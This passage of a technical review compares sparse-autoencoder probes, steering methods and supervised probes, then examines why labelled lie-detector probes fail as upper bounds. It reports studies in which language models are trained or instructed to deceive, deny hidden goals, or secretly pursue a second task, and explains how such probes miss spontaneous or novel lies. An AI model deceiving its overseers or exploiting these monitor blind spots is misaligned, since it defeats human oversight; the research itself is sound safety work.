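SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Noisy labels made the validation scores unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe didn't help there either. SAE probes were also often less robust to changes in the data. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

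An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. When their SAE probes and the ordinary baseline probes both used only the last token of each text, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the text raised the win rate to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more text than the baselines.

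Their results don't rule out better SAEs. When they compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a wide range of methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, so each had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The labelled methods learned each concept from 72 responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary responses.

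For detection, a method had to tell texts containing the concept from texts without it. The test included tricky examples that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered everyday instructions while the method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean:

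score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study with the same scoring, gives two examples. A model steered towards alcohol translated "good evening" into French correctly, then warned about excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing and got an overall score of 0.

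The next table gives the main results from Wu and colleagues, with each model's steering scores averaged over its two layers. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, their own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains a small adjustment to the activations.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
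|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With chance as the floor and difference-in-means as the skyline, the ordinary SAE recovers 0.44 of the gap in detection. Choosing the feature with labels instead of by its description raises this to 0.94. So for most concepts, the SAE contained a feature that could detect them, but it wasn't the one whose description matched. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions partly explain the SAEs' results.

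Choosing features with labels slightly lowered the steering scores. The difference between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was one of the best methods for detection but worked worse than the SAE for steering. A direction can separate texts very well even if the model doesn't use it to produce them. A supervised probe would therefore be far too low a skyline for a steering method.

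An unsteered model should score close to 0 on steering, because it will rarely mention the concept and a concept score of 0 makes the total 0. On the 9B model, with 0 as the floor, the SAE closed about 28% of the gap to LoRA and about 15% of the gap to prompting.

Prompting had the highest steering score on the larger model, although it used no labelled examples. GPT-4o mini or a similar model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and Gemma followed it. Prompting is a demanding comparison because Gemma's developers had trained the model to follow instructions. But it is a fair reference for practical use, since anyone who wants to steer such a model can prompt it instead.

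The full fine-tuning score is a much weaker reference point than its name suggests. Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts, because of the cost, and trained it on just the 72 positive examples for each concept. With thousands of examples it might have beaten prompting, so the score doesn't show how well Gemma could learn to include a concept.

### Better labels for the same features

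Jørgensen and Hansen argue that these results understate what SAEs can do. They named SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

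On Gemma 2 9B, steering with features from several of the forums scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their method on one layer and seven of the forums, but it also worked on a second layer they had held out. When they tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were as low as in AxBench, so the improvement probably isn't due to more lenient scoring.

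The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because the LoRA score is for the original benchmark's concepts, while the new SAE scores are for Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, perhaps because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that their features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score alone, so easier concepts can't explain the whole gain.

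Selection also affects the results. The new method searches all the features and tags for the best matches, so it finds the topics an SAE can steer well. AxBench starts with a given concept and requires a feature that can steer it, which is what someone with a particular use in mind would need. In one check, the features the new method chose steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so at least some of the gain came from choosing better features rather than better names. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

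Although the SAE was trained without labels, the steering method as a whole used thousands of posts that people had tagged. Its success is evidence that SAEs contain useful steering directions, but it doesn't show that someone without labels could find them.

### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Another defence of SAEs is that these experiments test them on the wrong kind of task. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs have done poorly when researchers already know which concept they want, and that their strength is finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, a hospital might use one to discover an unexpected sign of disease in its records, or an auditor might use one to find an unknown source of bias in a model. A supervised probe can't do this alone, because someone must first decide what to label.

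Kantamneni and colleagues made some discoveries of this kind. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but seemed to activate mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature helped them find grammar examples with wrong labels. Once they knew what to look for, they could also find both problems by studying the texts that ordinary logistic regression scored highest. That weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary, but they did find the problems with SAEs first.

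SAEs' ability to discover concepts is hard to measure, because the natural skyline would be a complete list of the concepts to discover. The supervised dictionary for GPT-2 Small comes closest to such a list. Comparing SAEs with it showed that they had missed most of the repeated names, even though those names affected the model's answer. An auditor without such a dictionary could not tell that anything was missing. A practical alternative would be to plant known flaws in a dataset and count how many of them researchers find with and without an SAE, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

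### When a probe beats fine-tuning

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a method that works with activations can be a higher reference than fine-tuning, contrary to what AxBench might suggest. The study used language models as judges, giving them two texts and asking which was better in some respect, such as which summary was more coherent. Three datasets were about the quality of writing and three were about common sense.

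Each contrast pair consisted of the same prompt ending in "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". The label-free probe was the PCA method from the original CCS experiments, and the supervised probe was logistic regression on the difference between the two activation vectors. Both probes use only that difference, so this is a closer comparison than the one with the ceiling in the original CCS experiments. The other reference points were LoRA and full fine-tuning, where the model outputs its choice as text.

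The label-free probe beat prompting in all but one test, and the supervised probe did better still. With the same number of training examples, about 5,000, the supervised probe beat both kinds of fine-tuning on all three sizes of Gemma 2. On the writing datasets, the fine-tuned models did considerably worse than the label-free probe. If full fine-tuning had been the only skyline, the label-free probe would have seemed to leave no room for improvement, even though labels could still improve it.

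Fine-tuning can change everything that a probe can read, so its best possible score should be at least as high. But it has to adjust far more weights than the few thousand in logistic regression. The contrast pairs also help the probe by cancelling most of what the two prompts have in common before training. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake the probe with enough labels. Fine-tuning was already much closer to the probe on the common-sense datasets, perhaps because the answers there are less subjective.

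The best reference depends on what a researcher wants to know. If the question is how much of the readable information a label-free probe has missed, the right comparison is a supervised probe on the same activations, even if fine-tuning scores higher. If the question is whether labels are worth collecting, it makes more sense to try both the supervised probe and fine-tuning with the number of labels people could realistically provide, and use the better score. Repeating this with several different numbers of labels would show where fine-tuning overtakes the probe, if it does. Steering should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, because steering along even an excellent probe's direction may have almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

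### Are sorted examples labels?

Some methods are described as unsupervised even though they need examples that someone has already sorted. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studies how the direction for a concept changes from layer to layer in a model. The concepts include formality, urgency and deception, and each has about 250 pairs of sentences in which only one sentence expresses the concept. The direction is the average activation for the sentences that express the concept minus the average for those that don't.

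Henry compared this direction with logistic regression on 17 concepts and six models, with 400 training sentences and 100 test sentences for each of the 102 combinations. The average AUROC was 0.965 for the difference between the averages and 0.998 for logistic regression. Henry concludes that when labels are unavailable, the unsupervised method recovers roughly 97% of a supervised method's performance.

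That percentage is the ratio of the two raw scores. Measured from chance, the simpler method recovers 0.93 of the gap. The average also includes a few large failures. The two methods were practically equal in half of the combinations, but logistic regression was better by 0.119 on average in the 22 where the simpler method scored below 0.95. Those 22 account for nearly four fifths of the total difference. The failures were mostly on deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation.

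More basically, the method shouldn't be called unsupervised, because calculating the two averages requires labels showing which sentences express the concept. Wu and colleagues use the same calculation in AxBench and count it as supervised. Makelov and colleagues used nearly the same one to build their supervised dictionary. In Henry's experiment, both methods learned from the same sentences with the same labels, so the difference between them measures how much performance is lost by using a simpler formula, not by having no labels.

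An error in Henry's data shows how much the method depends on them. In the original version, about 72% of the pairs for one concept, exfiltration, had their labels the wrong way round. If a share f of the pairs is reversed at random, the expected difference between the averages becomes

(1 − 2f) × the correct difference

For f = 0.72, the result is −0.44 times the correct difference, so the direction points the opposite way and is less than half as long. At f = 0.5, the result is zero. Henry had to correct the labels and recompute the direction.

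Another comparison in the same paper comes closer to measuring what the labels are worth. It takes the difference d between the two activation vectors in each pair and finds the main direction of these differences with a form of PCA that doesn't subtract their average. The calculation depends only on the products ddᵀ, which stay the same if d becomes −d. So apart from the final choice of sign, the method doesn't need to know which sentence in a pair expresses the concept. Henry reports that it scored only 0.005 to 0.007 lower than the difference between the averages, depending on the layer. (A breakdown of the same results by how well the two directions agree implies a larger gap, of about 0.03.)

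Even this method needs the pairs, and making them took some knowledge of the concept. Language models wrote the sentences, and Henry kept a pair only if several models agreed on its labels. That is easy enough for formality, but there would be no reliable way to sort sentences about a scientific claim that nobody can check. CCS avoids this problem because anyone can make its contrast pairs without knowing the answers.

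## When a supervised probe is not an upper bound

Researchers who study how to detect truth and lies usually use a probe trained on correct labels to estimate the best any probe could do. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained many such probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, but treated their best scores as lower bounds on what is achievable.

A supervised probe can do worse than an unsupervised method, and sometimes worse than random guessing. The four main causes are too few labels, wrong labels, labels that fit a second concept as well as they fit truth, and test examples that differ from the training examples.

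### Labelled probes that failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a lie-detecting probe that Azaria and Mitchell had proposed earlier that year. The probe is a small neural network trained on a late layer's activations, here from LLaMA 30B, for thousands of labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". To see whether the probe generalized, they left one topic out of the training data and tested on it. They then tested on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers.

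| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated fact wrong whenever it got the plain fact right, and would score below 20%. These probes scored somewhere in between. The extra training data for the last column included the plain version of every test statement and hundreds of labelled negations from the other topic, but accuracy was still poor.

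CCS scored 50% to 57% on pairs made from the same statements, no better than chance. It had mostly learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation. Scoring above 37% is therefore no evidence that CCS had learned to tell true statements from false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann also gave a more general reason for doubt. A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements they are sure are true or false. On those statements, "true" gets the same labels as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe that had learned either of the last two instead of truth would still pass the test, and adding more statements of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error.

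### Labels that fit two concepts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* studies an extreme case of this problem, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials. The four trials below are invented, and each is shown with a score the probe might give it.

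| Trial | User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

In trials A and B, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, just as the correct answer and the model's output were the same in the quirky models' Alice contexts. Training on either label therefore produces the same probe.

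The two labels differ in trials C and D, the only pair of rival trials for AUROC to compare. C scores above D, which is the wrong order if the label is the true bit (AUROC 0) and the right order if the label is the prescribed answer (AUROC 1).

The same happens with any number of rival trials. Take any pair in which one trial has a true bit of 1 and the other a true bit of 0. If the first scores higher, the pair counts towards the AUROC for truth. If the second scores higher, it counts towards the AUROC for the prescribed answer. A tie counts half towards each. Every pair therefore contributes exactly 1 to the two counts together, and

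AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

In the main experiment, Gemma 2 9B was trained with rewards to play the game until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, truth probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, using the same activations, scored 1.000, so the model still represented the truth. With chance as the floor, the headroom is −0.49 if the first set of probes is the skyline and 0.50 if the second is.

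The second kind of probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the paper has no comparison with equal numbers. But a shortage of examples would normally leave a probe near 0.5, and the first kind scored near 0. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. The model in that variant was following instructions to deceive, and it did so less reliably.

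When two concepts have the same labels in the training data, those labels don't determine which concept the probe will learn. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Even within one model, small changes can determine which of the two concepts a probe learns. In the paper, Llama 3.1 8B received 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When a new probe was trained on the ally trials for each wording, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with a separate reference wording and kept frozen for all 14, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Whether a label-free method with an AUROC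 of 0.7 looked good on those trials would therefore depend on which probe served as the skyline.

Freezing a probe isn't always better. When the model had to infer the bit, probes frozen after training on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for second concepts in probes from earlier research. One of their tests sets truth against obedience. The model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all the earlier probes but one scored below 0.4 for truth, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. A probe trained on almost 130,000 labelled responses scored 0.032, so a large number of labels is no protection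 if the labels fit the wrong concept too.

In another test, the researchers put a true answer and a false answer after the same instruction to play a character, such as a flat-earther, and the probe had to rank the true one higher. Two of the probes were trained on nearly the same data, true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. One used PCA on the differences between paired activations and scored 0.824. The other used logistic regression with the instruction as the label and scored 0.438. The two also differed in a word of the instructions and in how the researchers chose the layer, so this isn't a clean test of PCA against labels. But every training statement was true, so the labels recorded only the instruction, and fitting them more closely could easily have made the second probe worse at detecting truth.

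von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the obedience test. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The result on the characters is better evidence. There may be other concepts that they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe was nearly perfect on obedience and on two similar tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

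### Lies unlike those in the training data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes to detect misleading answers about facts in a prompt. The probes' AUROC was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the lies came from models instructed to deceive, and the rest were spontaneous.

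The researchers then measured how often each kind of lie scored above the truthful answer to the same question. For prompted lies, the rate was between 0.90 and 1.00. The table gives the rates for spontaneous lies.

| Model | Probe trained on the model's own answers | Probe trained on a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Three of the four probes are close to chance on spontaneous lies. This doesn't show in the overall scores because only 271 of the 2,979 lies from the 8B model were spontaneous, and only 122 of the 2,928 from the 70B model. A detector that ranked every prompted lie correctly and guessed on the spontaneous ones would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. A label-free method that reached 0.75 on spontaneous lies would beat all four probes on those lies, but it would look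 much worse than them if compared with their overall scores.

The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies are subtle. In one example, a model tells a religious leader that explosives had passed through its checks undetected. It discloses this in nearly the same words in both the truthful answer and the one labelled deceptive, and the probe's scores for the two differ by at most 0.01.

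Probes also do worse on new kinds of lie even when those lies are less subtle. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to lie about simple facts. With the most data and access to every layer they used, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds, such as pretending not to know the answer to a dangerous question.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a drop a better-matched training set could undo. Their baseline was a standard probe trained on true statements that followed an honest or a deceptive instruction. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and was 0.374 on one of them. They also trained a skyline on each dataset's own labels, and it scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples for nine of the ten.

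The study's second upper reference uses the best specialised training instruction for each dataset, chosen after seeing the test scores, and averaged 0.797. The best single probe averaged 0.721, which is 30% of the way from the baseline to this second reference but only about 11% of the way to a skyline of 0.99. The true figure for detecting lies could be somewhere between the two, because a probe trained and tested on one dataset can learn features specific to that dataset, such as the wording of prompts that invite lies.

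Training on labels can help very little under a shift like this. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned detectors on lies that open models had told. On unfamiliar cases, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned ones.

### How the skyline rises with more labels

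*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of how the number of labels affects probe performance. Its dataset, FIBS, has about 163,000 labelled transcripts from 28 sources, in which an assistant either does or doesn't contradict something established earlier in the conversation. The paper trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 of these transcripts, with equal numbers from each source in every training set except the full one. It then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. On the three largest models, performance was still improving at the full 152,980.

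A skyline fitted on a few hundred labels may therefore score well below what the same method would reach with more labels. Many supervised probes in the literature are trained on about that many, including the ceiling in the original CCS experiments, which had at most 600 labelled questions per dataset. The gain from extra labels depends on the task. The agents in the FIBS experiment were very unlike the training transcripts, whereas a probe tested on the dataset it was trained on may stop improving after far fewer labels.

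Goyal and colleagues give figures for that easier case. With activations from one layer, going from 100 labelled transcripts to 3,000 raised the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. Suppose a label-free method scores 0.94 and the floor is 0.5. It recovers 1.05 of the gap to the first skyline and 0.92 of the gap to the second. (Fine-tuning skylines rise with more labels too, as they did on GSM8K and Alpaca.)

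A simple model shows how a label-free method could win when labels are scarce. Suppose activations have d dimensions, true and false statements are centred at +μ and −μ, and the noise around each centre is bell-shaped with a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe that estimates the direction μ by averaging n labelled examples has an accuracy of approximately

Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The term d/n is the error in the estimated direction, and it approaches zero as n grows. With 4,096 dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 2, the best possible accuracy is 97.7%. The probe gets 83% with 300 labels and 96% with 3,000. PCA on 30,000 unlabelled examples would get more than 97% once someone had chosen its sign, because in this model the activations vary most along the truth direction. Real activations vary in many other ways, so PCA often fails on them, but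 unlabelled examples are much easier to collect.

The form of the probe can also limit the skyline. With all the FIBS training data, linear probes reached 0.89 on the model Kimi K3, and probes that combined information from many words and layers reached 0.98.

Adding more labels also doesn't always help. When Goyal and colleagues added transcripts of a single kind of lie, performance on other kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then fell slightly, while performance on the original kind kept rising. The FIBS probes kept improving on unfamiliar data, possibly because FIBS covers many kinds of falsehood.

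In one FIBS test, a method that needs no labels did about as well as the most flexible supervised probe. Eight models denied having a hidden goal that training had given them. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probability of an admission with that of a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### How to check for each cause

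A researcher who finds a label-free method level with its labelled skyline, or above it, can check for each cause separately.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Train the skyline on a quarter, half and all of the labels | The score is still rising at the full number |
| Wrong labels | Have people relabel the examples where the two methods disagree, without seeing either answer | The new labels often side with the label-free method |
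| Labels that fit two concepts | Find examples where the concepts disagree, and score the same probe against each | The probe predicts the other concept better than truth |
| A shift between training and test | Train a second probe on labelled examples from the test setting | The second probe does much better on held-out examples |

Wrong labels are a particular problem in lie detection, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They still warn that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, which would make the label "lie" wrong.

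The labels also depend on the judge that assigns them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues had GPT-4o label 200 answers from one of their trained models, using two versions of the judging instructions. GPT-4o labelled 57.5% of the answers deceptive under one version and 74.0% under the other. Across three models, the two versions led to different labels on 81 answers. A person who couldn't see either label reviewed all 81 and agreed with the newer version on 55 and the older on 24. The same blind review would work for disagreements between a label-free method and its skyline.

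Relabelling can lower a skyline as well as raise it. If the training and test labels share a systematic mistake, such as counting a popular myth as true, the labelled probe scores higher for learning the mistake and a method that tracks the truth scores lower. If only the training labels are poor, the label-free method has the advantage, as ICM did over human labels on Alpaca. To measure how much the training labels matter, researchers can correct a sample of them, retrain the skyline and test it on corrected labels.

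It can be hard to tell a second concept from an ordinary shift, because a probe trained in the test setting will usually outperform the original probe in both cases. The original probe's score helps distinguish them, because it moves towards 0.5 when the probe has lost its signal but falls well below 0.5 when the probe follows a concept opposed to truth, as the ally-trained probes did on rivals. If the second concept agrees with truth on most test examples, the score may still be high, and only examples chosen so that the two disagree will reveal the problem.
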